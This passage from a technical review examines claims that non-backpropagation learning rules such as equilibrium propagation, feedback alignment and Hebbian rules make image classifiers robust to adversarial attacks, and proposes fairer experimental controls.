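|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88 | 88 | 82 | 67 | 64 | 62 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 0.31 | 31 | 63 | 79 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 0.49 | 15 | 44 | 71 | 13 | 24 | 43 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 1.00 | 11 | 15 | 35 | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| Square, 3/255 | 62 | 81 | 82 | 42 | 55 | 58 |
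| Square, 8/255 | 13 | 47 | 50 | 12 | 24 | 32 |
| AutoAttack, 3/255 | 20 | 63 (doubtful) | 72 | 15 | 27 | 51 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 5 | 15 (doubtful) | 21 | 7 | 6 | 17 |

The EP network did much better than the BP network against PGD at small budgets, and it also did better against Square, which uses no gradients. The gap under Square was 34 points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while the sampling error for 600 images is about 2 points. So the evidence for a real difference between these two networks is stronger than the evidence for most of the feedback alignment results.

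EP's advantage shrinks as the attacks get stronger. On CIFAR-100, the EP network was 12 points more accurate than the BP network under AutoAttack at 3/255, but at 8/255 accuracy was 6 percent for EP and 7 percent for BP. The two AutoAttack figures for EP on CIFAR-10 are doubtful because all five numbers in that row, from clean accuracy to the largest budget, are identical to those in the $\ell_2$ PGD row. Two different attacks with different budgets are very unlikely to match this closely, and a copying error seems the most likely explanation.

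The attacks also seem to have been too weak. An ordinary BP-trained network normally has no robust accuracy at 8/255, but this one kept 5 percent on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network scored higher under the weakest PGD attack (85 percent) than on clean images (82 percent), so the two figures probably come from different images or runs.

Mansingh and colleagues also used Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which has no fixed budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times a loss on the raw scores. As $c$ rose from 0.005 to 1, the EP network's accuracy fell from 42 to 8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 51 to 29 percent on CIFAR-100. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always turn it into an image of another class. The EP network therefore kept 29 percent on CIFAR-100 only because the search stopped early or the penalty on size was still too strong,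 so this figure is not a robust accuracy at any budget. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's accuracy at the largest $c$ was 21 percent, compared with 8 percent for the EP network.

The paper's summary averages accuracy over all attacks and strengths, which on CIFAR-10 gives 58 percent for EP, 60 and 61 percent for two adversarially trained networks, and 43 percent for BP. The average makes EP look almost as robust as adversarial training because it includes many weak attacks. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.49, the adversarially trained network in the table was 27 points ahead of EP.

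### Attacking a network that settles

An attack on a settling network has to differentiate through the settling. Let $J$ be the derivative of one time step with respect to the activities, and $K$ its derivative with respect to the image, both at the steady state. The exact sensitivity of the settled activities to the image is

$$\frac{ds_*}{dx}=(I-J)^{-1}K=K+JK+J^2K+\cdots$$

Following the computation back through $t$ steps gives the first $t$ terms of the sum. If the influence of a step shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each further step, an attack that goes back 10 steps misses about 35 percent of the sum, and one that goes back 70 steps misses less than 0.1 percent. An attack that goes back very few steps can miss the whole sum. In the EP network of Mansingh and colleagues, accuracy stayed at 10 percent for the first three time steps because the image's influence had not yet reached the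 last of the four settling layers.

They made PGD examples using 10 to 70 settling steps, and they describe the gradients as exact. Accuracy under attack fell as the number of steps increased, but the curves for 60 and 70 steps overlapped within their error bars. The attack therefore differentiated through the settling dynamics, and more steps would probably have changed little.

Mansingh and colleagues take this as strong evidence against gradient masking, since a gradient that vanished near the steady state would have made the network look more robust with more steps. That reasoning rules out one kind of masking, but large margins in the output layer could still flatten the cross-entropy loss at any number of steps. The listed CIFAR-100 training settings include 250 free-phase steps, so an attacker should also check that the network still misclassifies the attacked images after 250 steps.

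Mansingh and colleagues attribute the robustness to the settling process, which they argue removes small input perturbations because nearby inputs fall into the same attractor, a steady state that draws in nearby states. This would work if the image were only the starting point of the dynamics. But an EP network holds the image fixed throughout, so a perturbed image keeps affecting the activities, and the network settles into the steady state for the perturbed image. In the two-unit example, feedback increases the change in output per unit of input from 0.5 to 0.667. The output grows by the same factor, so in this linear case feedback leaves the ratio of score to gradient unchanged. Real EP networks are not linear and may behave differently, and Mansingh and colleagues leave a detailed proof to future work.

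### The missing comparison

Mansingh and colleagues did not train their recurrent network with BPTT. Their BP network has no feedback connections, and each of its convolutional layers is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales activities during training. The EP network's energy function contains no normalisation step. The two networks therefore differ in at least their learning rule, recurrence and normalisation. The study shows that the trained EP network is harder to attack than the trained BP network, but it does not show that EP is the reason.

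Of the several versions of the EP update that the software offered, the symmetric one performed best under attack. It also follows the exact gradient most closely, as the two-unit example shows. This is weak evidence against the learning rule as the source of the robustness, because if an inexact gradient were the source, the less exact versions should have done better. They may have done worse because they trained worse networks.

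Evidence from related networks suggests that settling to a steady state is not enough on its own to make a network robust. Deep equilibrium models also compute a steady state, usually of a single layer and with a standard equation solver. Mansingh and colleagues report that later experiments contradicted the expectation that these models would resist small perturbations, and that researchers usually combine them with adversarial training. They also report that earlier evaluations attacked the models with approximate gradients. Deep equilibrium models need not have the symmetric feedback of an EP network, so results on them cannot replace the missing comparison.

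In the 2025 paper *Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models*, Mansingh, Kenyon and Teti trained feedforward networks to imitate the steady states of EP networks. They report that the feedforward networks were about as robust to white-box and black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and classified images much faster. If this holds up, a network can have whatever robustness the EP networks have without settling at test time. The feedforward networks were presumably trained with BP, which would mean that BP can also find weights this robust when given suitable targets. But imitation could copy large margins as well as real robustness, so the attacks should include one that uses a loss on the raw scores. Both EP robustness studies are workshop papers, according to the index ML Anthology.

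The decisive experiment compares the published EP network with two others. One has the same architecture, starting weights and data but learns by BPTT. The other is a feedforward network without batch normalisation. Training an EP network on CIFAR-10 took Mansingh and colleagues about 10 hours, so running several seeds should be practical. If the EP and BPTT networks are equally robust and both beat the feedforward one, the advantage comes from the recurrent architecture. If only the EP network is robust, the next step is to reduce $\beta$, because an advantage that comes from EP's inexact gradient should disappear as $\beta$ approaches zero.

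Experimenters can also vary the strength of the feedback. Weaker feedback brings a network closer to an ordinary feedforward one, so if the recurrence makes the network robust, robustness should fall as the feedback weakens. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST at feedback strengths of 0.1 and 0.01, and accuracy exceeded 97 percent when all layers learned. The paper also reports excellent robustness in deep networks, but to random Gaussian noise in the weights and activities rather than to adversarial examples.

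Random noise is a much easier test than an attack because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. The EP networks of Mansingh and colleagues also beat the other models on every type of image corruption except contrast changes, but this is equally weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

### Hebbian and layer-local rules

*Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* comes closest to a proper two-by-two design. Its networks follow Dale's law, the observation that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Here every unit excites, so no weight may be negative. The hidden layers learn by

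$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\, z_j\Big(x_i-\sum_k z_k w_{ik}\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $z_j$ the activity of a hidden unit and $\eta$ the learning rate. The sum is the layer's own reconstruction of the input $x_i$. Each active unit therefore strengthens its connections to whatever the layer as a whole has not yet explained, and the units compete to explain the input. The output layer combines a similar rule with random changes to the weights, which the network keeps or reverses according to their effect on the error.

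The study trained networks with and without the sign constraint, using the new rule and BP. For one hidden layer on MNIST, with BP training the output layer in every case, clean accuracy was:

| Clean accuracy, MNIST (%) | BP | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| No sign constraint | 98.26 | 97.45 |
| Nonnegative weights | 94.47 | 94.20 |

The constraint lowers performance by more than three points under either rule, while the choice of rule changes it by less than one. Comparing an unconstrained BP network with a constrained Hebbian one would therefore have made the drop look like an effect of the rule, when it comes almost entirely from the constraint.

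The study attacked only the constrained networks. The BP network lost accuracy sharply under FGSM and PGD, while the network trained with the new rule was more robust. Both networks have the constraint, so the constraint alone cannot explain the difference. Neither can sparsity, since about 90 percent of the weights were zero under both rules. The study attributes the difference to the features each rule learns. The new rule captures central strokes that many versions of a digit share, whereas BP strengthens connections at the edges of digits, which separate the classes better.

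That explanation is plausible, but the strongest attack used was PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01, and the caption of the robustness curves does not name the dataset. It is also unclear whether the hidden layers or the unusual output layer made the difference. Attacking the existing networks with Hebbian hidden layers and a BP-trained output layer would answer this, and attacking the unconstrained networks would show whether the rule still helps without Dale's law.

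In the same experiments, networks trained by another Hebbian rule, the competitive method of Krotov and Hopfield, lost accuracy gradually under FGSM but sharply under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have made them look robust. A robustness comparison would also be meaningless at a depth where BP fails to train. With ten hidden layers and nonnegative weights, the new rule reached 91.33 percent accuracy on MNIST but BP reached only 11.35 percent.

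*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) trains each layer separately to arrange the images of each class in well-shaped clusters. It tests the network with FGSM, computed from the trained weights, and with white noise added to the images. Accuracy fell as either grew stronger, but more slowly for deeper layers, and the clusters were still visible at a budget of 0.15. The method changes both how the network is trained and what it is trained to do. BP could be tested on the same geometric objective by minimising it for all layers at once. If the resulting network were equally robust, the robustness would be due to the objective rather than the layer-by-layer training. FGSM alone is also too weak an attack to support a conclusion about robustness.

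Two lines of work from 2022 provide less evidence. One tested Hebbian/anti-Hebbian learning, which strengthens the most active units and weakens the others, mainly on corrupted inputs. The other tested EKDAA, another local rule, with black-box attacks.

### A searched architecture with mixed rules

Hamzaoui and Baghdadi used an automatic search to choose both the operation and the learning rule for each part of a network. The candidate rules were feedback alignment and its sign-symmetry variants. The resulting network has 95.16 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they attribute its robustness to the mixture of rules. A comparison with their ResNet-56 networks, which differ from one another mainly in the learning rule, suggests a different explanation.

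| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-56, BP | ResNet-56, four other rules | Searched network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed | 59.6 | 47.8 to 65.4 | 90.9 |
| Five pixels changed | 28.2 | 34.4 to 38.0 | 84.9 |
| Square, 8/255 | 51.6 | 34.6 to 55.3 | 58.5 |
| Transfer, 8/255 | 44.7 | 25.0 to 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Auto-PGD, 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 33.6 | 67.0 |

With five pixels changed, switching rules within ResNet-56 moved accuracy by at most 10 points. Switching to the searched network moved it by at least 47. (The text once describes the BP network as a ResNet-20, although the results label it ResNet-56. If the text is right, even the comparison of rules includes a change of depth.)

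The training recipe changed along with the architecture. The searched network trained for 600 passes through the data, with an extra output partway through the network and with cutout, which blanks out a 16-by-16 square in each training image. The ResNets followed settings from the earlier feedback alignment benchmark. Learning to classify images with a missing patch may well help a network tolerate a few altered pixels, regardless of the learning rule.

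The white-box results look unreliable because attacks with full access to the weights did less damage than images transferred from another model. The transferred images reduced accuracy to 53.5 percent at 8/255, while Auto-PGD reduced it only to 67.0 percent at the same budget. Even at the much larger budget of 0.35, PGD reduced it only to 60.6 percent. These published figures suggest that the gradient attacks used the pseudo-gradient of the feedback layers, but no one has re-attacked the model to confirm this. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi argue that different rules in different layers present the attacker with a moving target. That might describe an attack on the training signal, but the weights are fixed once training ends.

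They retrained the searched architecture with a single learning rule in every layer to compare gradient variance. They also assigned rules to layers at random, and clean accuracy hardly changed for three of the four assignments, at 94.83 to 94.88 percent. But they report no attacks on these networks, and no copy of the searched network trained by BP with the same recipe. That copy would be the most useful addition to the study.

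Another version of the search included Hebbian layers, and the network it produced had a clean error of 18.08 percent. In the published code, these layers update their weights during the forward pass. If the updates continue at test time, every query changes the network, including the attacker's. An experimenter has to freeze these layers before any attack, because robust accuracy is meaningful only for a fixed function.

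### Forward-forward networks

Forward-forward training also changes how a network gives its answer. Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describes the standard version for MNIST. The label is written into the image itself, in ten pixels of the black border. A positive example carries the correct label and a negative one a wrong label. Each layer has its own objective, the goodness

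$$g_l=\sum_j a_{lj}^2,$$

where $a_{lj}$ is the activity of unit $j$ in layer $l$. The layer adjusts its weights to push $g_l$ above a threshold for positive examples and below it for negative ones. No error passes from one layer to another.

One way to classify a new image is to write each of the ten labels into it in turn and choose the label with the highest total goodness. The score for class $c$ is then

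$$z_c(x)=\sum_l g_l\big(x^{(c)}\big),$$

with $x^{(c)}$ the image carrying label $c$. This is the function to attack. PGD has to differentiate through all ten passes and through all the layers below each goodness term. The algorithm published by Beigzad and Verma (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward–Forward Learning*, cuts the connection between layers, so an attack on that code would see only the first layer's share of the gradient. Large scores are another danger, since a sum of squares over a thousand units can easily produce margins that stall the cross-entropy loss.

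BP can train the same classifier by applying cross-entropy to the scores $z_c$. That network is the right comparison, because an ordinary network with ten outputs computes a different kind of function. Depth also complicates the comparison. Adamson found that deeper layers start to improve later than shallow ones, and that the accuracy of the shallow layers tracks the whole network's accuracy more closely than that of the deeper layers does. A deep forward-forward network may therefore behave like a shallower one, while a BP network with the same number of layers may use its depth differently.

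Studies of clean accuracy show how easily a change in architecture can confound a comparison of learning rules. Beigzad and Verma report that their improved rule raised MNIST accuracy from 92.00 to 94.45 percent and Fashion-MNIST accuracy from 81.0 to 84.5 percent (their abstract gives smaller gains, of 1.45 and 1.5 points). But the baseline had two hidden layers of 500 units, and the improved version had three layers of 500 to 700, so some of the gain may come from the larger network.

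### Predictive coding and target propagation

Predictive coding can mean a learning rule or an architecture, and the difference decides what a robustness result shows. As a rule, it gives each layer's activity $h_l$ a prediction from the layer below and minimises the total squared error

$$E=\tfrac12\sum_l\|e_l\|^2,\qquad e_l=h_l-\sigma(W_l h_{l-1}).$$

During training, the output is fixed at the correct answer and the hidden activities shift until $E$ stops falling. Setting the derivative with respect to $h_l$ to zero gives

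$$e_l=W_{l+1}^{\top}\big(\sigma'(z_{l+1})\odot e_{l+1}\big),$$

where $z_{l+1}=W_{l+1}h_l$. Apart from where it applies the slope $\sigma'$, this is the recursion that BP uses for its error signals, evaluated at the shifted activities. When the output error is small, the activities shift very little and the weight updates come close to those of BP. One would therefore expect a small difference in robustness.

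Nothing fixes the output at test time, so the error $E$ reaches zero when every layer equals its prediction. An ordinary forward pass produces this state. A network trained by this rule therefore computes the same kind of function as its counterpart trained with BP, so the comparison needs no special architecture and the attack needs no settling steps.

As an architecture, predictive coding adds feedback connections that stay active at test time. Mansingh and colleagues summarise several studies of such architectures, none of which isolates the effect of a learning rule. Predify, by Choksi and colleagues, adds trained feedback to existing networks and reports better robustness, but the attacks followed the network through very few time steps. LCANets, which put a layer with competition between units in front of an ordinary network, resisted corruptions and black-box attacks but were vulnerable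 to white-box attacks. In 2020, Kim and colleagues combined such competition with top-down feedback, but they tested only adversarial examples transferred from other networks.

Target propagation leaves the architecture alone as well. In its common form, it gives layer $l$ the target

$$\hat h_l=h_l+g_{l+1}(\hat h_{l+1})-g_{l+1}(h_{l+1}),$$

where $g_{l+1}$ is a learned approximate inverse of the layer above. Each layer then adjusts its weights to bring its activity closer to its target. The inverses serve only for training. Once the experimenter discards them, an ordinary feedforward network remains, and BP can train an identical one. Any difference in robustness between the two under the same strong attack would be easier to attribute to the rule than in an EP network.

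### Spiking networks and surrogate gradients

A spiking unit adds up its input in a potential $u$ and sends a pulse when $u$ reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 1, its output is 1 if $u\ge1$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Training by BP therefore substitutes a smooth surrogate for the derivative. A simple choice is

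$$\psi(u)=\max\big(0,\;1-|u-1|/w\big),$$

a triangle of width $w$ on each side of the threshold.

Mansingh and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which spiking networks trained with BP resisted gradient attacks better than ordinary networks. Both kinds of network were trained with BP, so a non-BP rule cannot explain the difference. It could come from the spiking architecture, from how the network converts pixels into spikes, or from weak attacks. To test a local learning rule, one would train the same spiking network with that rule and with surrogate-gradient BP, then compare their robustness.

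The usual gradient check does not work here because the exact input gradient is zero for almost every image. A small enough change to a pixel leaves all the pulses unchanged. The attack therefore has to use a surrogate gradient, and its success depends on the surrogate's width $w$. For a unit with a potential of 0.4, the triangular surrogate is zero at $w=0.5$ and 0.4 at $w=1$. With the narrow triangle, the attack gets no gradient through this unit, although a larger change to the image could make it fire.

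An experimenter should attack with surrogate gradients of several shapes and widths, not just the one used in training, and combine the results image by image. If the network converts pixels into random pulses, the experimenter should average each gradient over many draws. Attacks that use only the predicted label also help because they need no surrogate, though random pulses can disrupt their search for the decision boundary.

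## Training the two networks on equal terms

Two networks with the same architecture can still differ in how well they were trained. Most learning rules without exact gradients reach lower clean accuracy than backpropagation (BP), and each rule works best with its own learning rate and optimiser. Either difference can change the score under attack, even if the learning rule itself has no effect on robustness.

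### Why clean accuracy confounds the comparison

On ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every image the same label has 10 percent accuracy at every perturbation budget, whereas an ordinary BP network has zero at 8/255. The constant classifier therefore has higher robust accuracy, even though it is useless. Many papers instead report how many points of accuracy a network loses under attack, or what share of its clean accuracy it keeps. The constant classifier gets the best possible result on both measures, because its accuracy doesn't change under attack.

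When Tristany Farinha and colleagues chose learning rates by accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, they ended up with much larger values for backpropagation and with networks that had learned nothing.

Smaller differences in accuracy are common. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout trained the same networks on CIFAR-10 with each rule and two optimisers, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adapts the step size separately for each weight.

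| Clean error, CIFAR-10 (%) | BP | FA | DFA | uSF | brSF | frSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, SGD | 14.23 | 46.69 | 54.21 | 16.22 | 16.02 | 16.86 |
| LeNet, Adam | 15.92 | 40.67 | 37.59 | 16.34 | 17.08 | 16.83 |
| ResNet-20, SGD | 8.63 | 32.16 | 45.94 | 10.05 | 11.02 | 11.20 |
| ResNet-20, Adam | 10.01 | 29.59 | 32.16 | 10.59 | 11.08 | 11.22 |

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout call the accuracy of these networks complementary to their robustness and point to a known trade-off between the two. Attacking with the wrong gradient probably explains most of the apparent robustness of the FA and DFA networks. But if a smaller advantage remained when the attack used the true gradient, the 20 to 37 point gap in clean accuracy could still explain it.

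The optimiser matters almost as much as the learning rule. Replacing SGD with Adam lowers the error of the DFA-trained LeNet by nearly 17 points and raises that of the BP-trained one by almost 2, which cuts the gap between them from 40 points to 22. The optimiser also affects the weights. In a ResNet-56 trained with DFA and SGD, the forward weights of the first layers grew far larger than the feedback weights. A robustness result for DFA is therefore specific to the optimiser used. Experimenters should run both rules with both optimisers and compare the best version of each rule.

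### Ways to match accuracy

The cleanest solution is to use a task on which the rules are already about equally accurate. With LeNet on MNIST, the test error was 0.91 percent for BP, 0.91 to 0.97 percent for the sign-symmetry rules, 1.61 percent for DFA and 1.70 percent for FA. But results on MNIST often fail to carry over to photographs. On CIFAR-10, comparing BP with FA at equal accuracy requires making the BP network less accurate, and each way of doing this has side effects.

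Stopping BP early takes the least compute of the ways to match the two networks' accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, a 2022 study of recurrent networks, Liu, Ghosh and colleagues stopped BP when its test accuracy matched that of a more brain-like rule, to check that their findings did not depend on the difference in accuracy. In a test of adversarial robustness, early stopping can bias the result in either direction. The stopped network may not have learned all the fragile features yet, which would make BP look more robust than it is after full training. It also tends to have small margins, so cross-entropy attacks work well on it, while the fully trained FA network may have margins large enough to stall them, making BP look less robust by comparison. Using an attack loss based on the raw scores removes this second bias.

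A smaller BP network can train to the end and still match the other network's accuracy. But it has a different architecture, and it may be too small to represent a robust solution. For example, on Min and Vidal's ten-cluster data, a network with five hidden units cannot learn every cluster centre with any learning rule.

It is more informative to train many networks with each rule, under different settings, and plot their robust accuracy against their clean accuracy. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) uses the Pareto frontier for this. A network is on the frontier if no other network beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. If the new rule's frontier lies above BP's over a range of clean accuracies, differences in clean accuracy cannot explain the new rule's higher robust accuracy. This comparison requires both frontiers to cover some of the same clean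 accuracies, so the BP runs must include some deliberately poor settings.

The frontier includes only the best results, so it favors networks whose robustness was overestimated. If the attack stalls on one network, that network will appear far more robust than the others and define the curve. The PEPITA study's comparison at 13 levels of MNIST accuracy has this weakness, since for each level it kept the networks that did best under PGD. Experimenters should attack every network on the frontier again, with stronger attacks, before they compare the curves.

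Another option is to leave the networks unchanged and score only the images that both classify correctly, so that both start at 100 percent. With the SGD errors above, the ResNet-20 networks trained with BP and FA both classify between 5,921 and 6,784 of the 10,000 test images correctly. But the constant classifier also starts at 100 percent on the images it shares with BP, which all belong to one class, and it stays there under every attack. A network that overuses a few labels gets part of the same benefit. The shared images are also the easier ones, on which the more accurate network probably has unusually large margins. Reporting the results separately for each class exposes the overuse of labels but does not remove the bias toward easier images.

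Early stopping and the accuracy–robustness curve work well together because they have different weaknesses. The shared-image score is a useful addition, provided the two networks use all the labels about equally often.

### How much ordinary hyperparameters matter

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the weight decay (which constantly pulls the weights towards zero) and the number of images per update. Zimmer and Karame measured how much these settings affect the robustness of BP networks to black-box attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, changing one setting at a time. They used two attacks with a budget of 8/255: Square, with only 500 queries, and a transfer attack that made its adversarial images using ten other networks. The table gives some of their results for a single network.

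| Learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Under transfer (%) | Under Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.08 | 95 | 0 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 |

All of these networks learned by BP, with the same architecture and data. Someone who believed that the first and fourth rows came from different learning rules would report a 48-point gain against transfer attacks. This apparent gain would come with lower clean accuracy, as it often does in papers on brain-like rules.

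Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite trends to smoothness. A high learning rate tends to lead SGD to flatter regions of the loss, where the loss also changes more smoothly with the input. Fooling a smooth network takes larger perturbations, which makes Square less effective. But attackers usually make transferred images on networks that are also smooth, so those images fool smooth targets more often. Flatness in the weights is roughly proportional to smoothness in the input, a relation they support with measurements.

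The low learning rate changed how easily two limited attacks find adversarial examples, but this does not show that it makes a BP network robust. White-box attacks, which the study did not include, normally reduce the accuracy of such networks to zero at this budget. The main lesson for comparing learning rules is that a new rule can change the effective learning rate, and so the score under a black-box attack, without removing any adversarial examples.

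### Giving both rules the same chance

A fair search gives each rule the same number of trials. Suppose two rules are equally good on average, and the measured robust accuracy of each roughly follows a bell curve across settings, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 50 trials is then about 11 points above the average, and the best of 5 trials about 6 points above it. The rule with more trials wins by more than 5 points, even though the rules are equally good. Searching can raise robust accuracy substantially. After 100 trials, Zimmer and Karame's best settings for a single network gave 51 percent accuracy under transfer attacks, compared with an average of 8 percent in their earlier runs, though clean accuracy fell by 5 points.

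The ranges can differ between the two rules, because a learning rate of 0.01 can have quite different effects in BP and DFA. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout tried 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 for each rule. For LeNet on CIFAR-10 with SGD, the best value was the highest for BP (0.1) and the lowest for DFA (0.0001). The true optimum for DFA may therefore lie below 0.0001, and the limited range may partly explain its 54.21 percent error. Extending the range whenever the best value falls on its edge would address this problem. The study also used the same weight decay of 0.0001 for every rule on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether another value would have suited FA or DFA better.

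For BP, Zimmer and Karame's ranges are a reasonable starting point: learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.4, weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01, momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 and batches of 32 to 2,048 images. Learning rates and weight decay values should be spaced by a constant factor, since the useful values span several orders of magnitude.

Both rules also need the same selection criterion, and clean accuracy on validation images is the safest. Accuracy under attack looks more relevant but is risky if the attack is weak. For a setting $k$, the measured figure is

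$$\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}_k = \mathrm{RA}_k + M_k, \qquad M_k \ge 0,$$

where $M_k$ is the share of images that have adversarial examples the attack missed. If the true value $\mathrm{RA}_k$ is close to zero for every setting, as one expects without adversarial training, the search simply picks the setting with the largest $M_k$. More trials make this worse, because they offer more chances to find a setting on which the attack fails. Ordinary noise averages out when the experimenter retrains the chosen setting with new starting weights, but masking does not, because the same setting tends to produce it again.

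Finding the most robust setting of each learning rule requires selecting with a strong attack, one that uses the true gradient, a loss on the raw scores and several restarts. It also helps to reserve one kind of attack for the final test, just as one keeps test images out of training. A setting that scored best because of a weakness in the selection attack will then often fail the final test.

The images used for selection must be separate from the test images. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images for selection. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses a tenth of the training set as an adversarial validation set. It also tests ordinary networks at a quarter of the usual budgets, or 2/255 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, to get a clear comparison. Smaller budgets are also good practice when testing learning rules, because at 8/255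 the ordinary networks may all score zero, which would hide any differences between them.

### Simple controls for the BP side

Comparing the new rule with a well-tuned BP network shows whether it beats the usual method, but not why. To find the reason, the experimenter can add parts of the new rule to BP one at a time.

The simplest control is a BP network whose learning rate and weight decay are chosen for robustness, using the same strong attack and the same number of trials as for the new rule. Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work that links the product of these two settings to an implicit penalty on the network's derivatives. If the control matches the new rule's robustness, a BP user could have achieved the same result by tuning these two settings.

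Another control trains BP on noisy images. Each training image becomes $x+\sigma v$, where $v$ is random with variance one in every pixel value. For a network with one output $f$, a target $t$ and squared error, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\sigma v)-t)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-t)^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

if $f$ is close to linear over the distance of the noise. Training thus penalises steep responses to the input. The network cannot satisfy the penalty just by shrinking its output, because the output still has to reach the target, so the ratio of margin to gradient should improve somewhat.

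This control is especially relevant to PEPITA, whose second pass shows the network slightly altered images throughout training. Training a BP network on images with added random noise of the same length as PEPITA's error pattern $Fe$ would show whether any such alteration has the same effect. The experimenter should recompute the length for every image, since $Fe$ shrinks as the error does.

### Gradient noise at the rule's own angle

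The most specific control is to train a backpropagation network with random errors in its updates, as large as those the new rule makes. This tests whether robustness comes from inexact updates in general or from the new rule's particular errors.

*Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott, 2018) made a similar comparison for clean accuracy, adding random noise to the error signals of backpropagation (BP) with about the same variance as the signals themselves. The noisy signals stayed at about 45 degrees from the true gradient throughout training, much like those of feedback alignment (FA) with sign-symmetric feedback. In a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, BP's error was 11.0 percent with or without the noise, compared with 35.6 percent for plain FA. Noise centred on the gradient therefore does not explain why FA trains deep networks badly. Moskovitz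 and colleagues did not test any of these networks on adversarial examples.

To adapt the method to other rules, one can use a decomposition from Liu and colleagues. Let $g$ be the true gradient for the weights of one layer, written as a long vector, and $\hat g$ the rule's update before the learning rate scales it. Then

$$\hat g = \rho\, g + e, \qquad \rho=\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{g\cdot g}, \qquad e\cdot g=0 .$$

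The number $\rho$ is the length of the step along the gradient, relative to a BP step, and $e$ is the error perpendicular to the gradient. With $\kappa=\|e\|/\|g\|$, the angle $\theta$ between the update and the gradient satisfies $\tan\theta=\kappa/\rho$ when $\rho>0$.

The construction has four steps:

1. Train a network with the rule under test. At regular intervals, compute the true gradient on the same images and record $\rho$ and $\kappa$ for every layer.
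2. Train the control with BP from the same starting weights. At each update, draw a random vector $u$ for every layer and remove its component along the control's own gradient $g$, which leaves $u_\perp = u-\frac{u\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g$.
3. Replace the gradient by
$$\tilde g=\rho\, g+\kappa\,\|g\|\,\frac{u_\perp}{\|u_\perp\|},$$
with the values of $\rho$ and $\kappa$ recorded at that stage of training.
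4. Check that the measured angles agree with the recorded ones, layer by layer.

For example, if the gradient has length 10 and the rule has $\rho=0.2$ and $\kappa=1.13$, the control moves 2 units along the gradient and 11.3 units in a random direction perpendicular to it. The angle between this step and the gradient is 80 degrees, which is typical of the values Akrout cites for FA in deep networks.

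The recording has to come from a network trained with the rule itself, because nothing in BP training adapts the weights to FA's feedback matrices. Each layer also needs its own value, because a single average angle would give some layers too much noise and others too little. Moskovitz and colleagues found that, in deep networks, FA's signals came closer to the gradient in the top layers but not in the lower ones.

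Definitions of the angle also vary. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) defines alignment using the error signals $\delta_l$ instead of the weight updates. For one image the two angles are equal, because both updates multiply their error signal by the same activities $h_{l-1}$. After averaging over a batch they can differ, and the control should match the batch updates, because these change the weights. With Adam, one also has to compare the optimiser's steps, because Adam rescales each weight's update and shortens steps that are mostly noise.

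Matching the angle alone would not be enough. Liu and colleagues studied rules for recurrent networks that leave out parts of the gradient, and found $\rho$ between 0.02 and 0.3. These rules led to more sharply curved regions of the loss and generalised worse than exact gradients did. When Liu and colleagues multiplied BP's updates by $\rho$, without adding any error, BP also tended towards sharp regions and generalised worse, so the shorter step along the gradient was enough to produce the effect. The test therefore needs a BP network with shortened steps and no noise as well as the noisy one.

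Together with the results of Zimmer and Karame, this suggests that a rule with a small $\rho$ should act like BP with a low learning rate, and produce networks that resist transferred images better but do worse against Square. The published figures support only the part about Square. In Hamzaoui and Baghdadi's experiments, the FA-trained ResNet-56 did 17 points worse than the BP-trained one under Square, but also about 20 points worse under transfer. Its clean accuracy was 26 points lower, which confounds the comparison and makes it weak evidence either way.

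### Random errors and persistent errors

An important limitation of the noisy control is that it draws a new random direction at every step, so its errors partly cancel over time. FA uses the same feedback matrices throughout, so its errors may point in a similar direction for many steps. If the gradient stays about the same for 100 steps, the moves along it add up to 100 times the length of one move, but the random moves add up to only about 10 times the length of one.

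| Angle of each step | Noise relative to the part along the gradient | Angle of the sum of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.0 | 6° |
| 60° | 1.7 | 10° |
| 80° | 5.7 | 30° |
| 85° | 11.4 | 49° |

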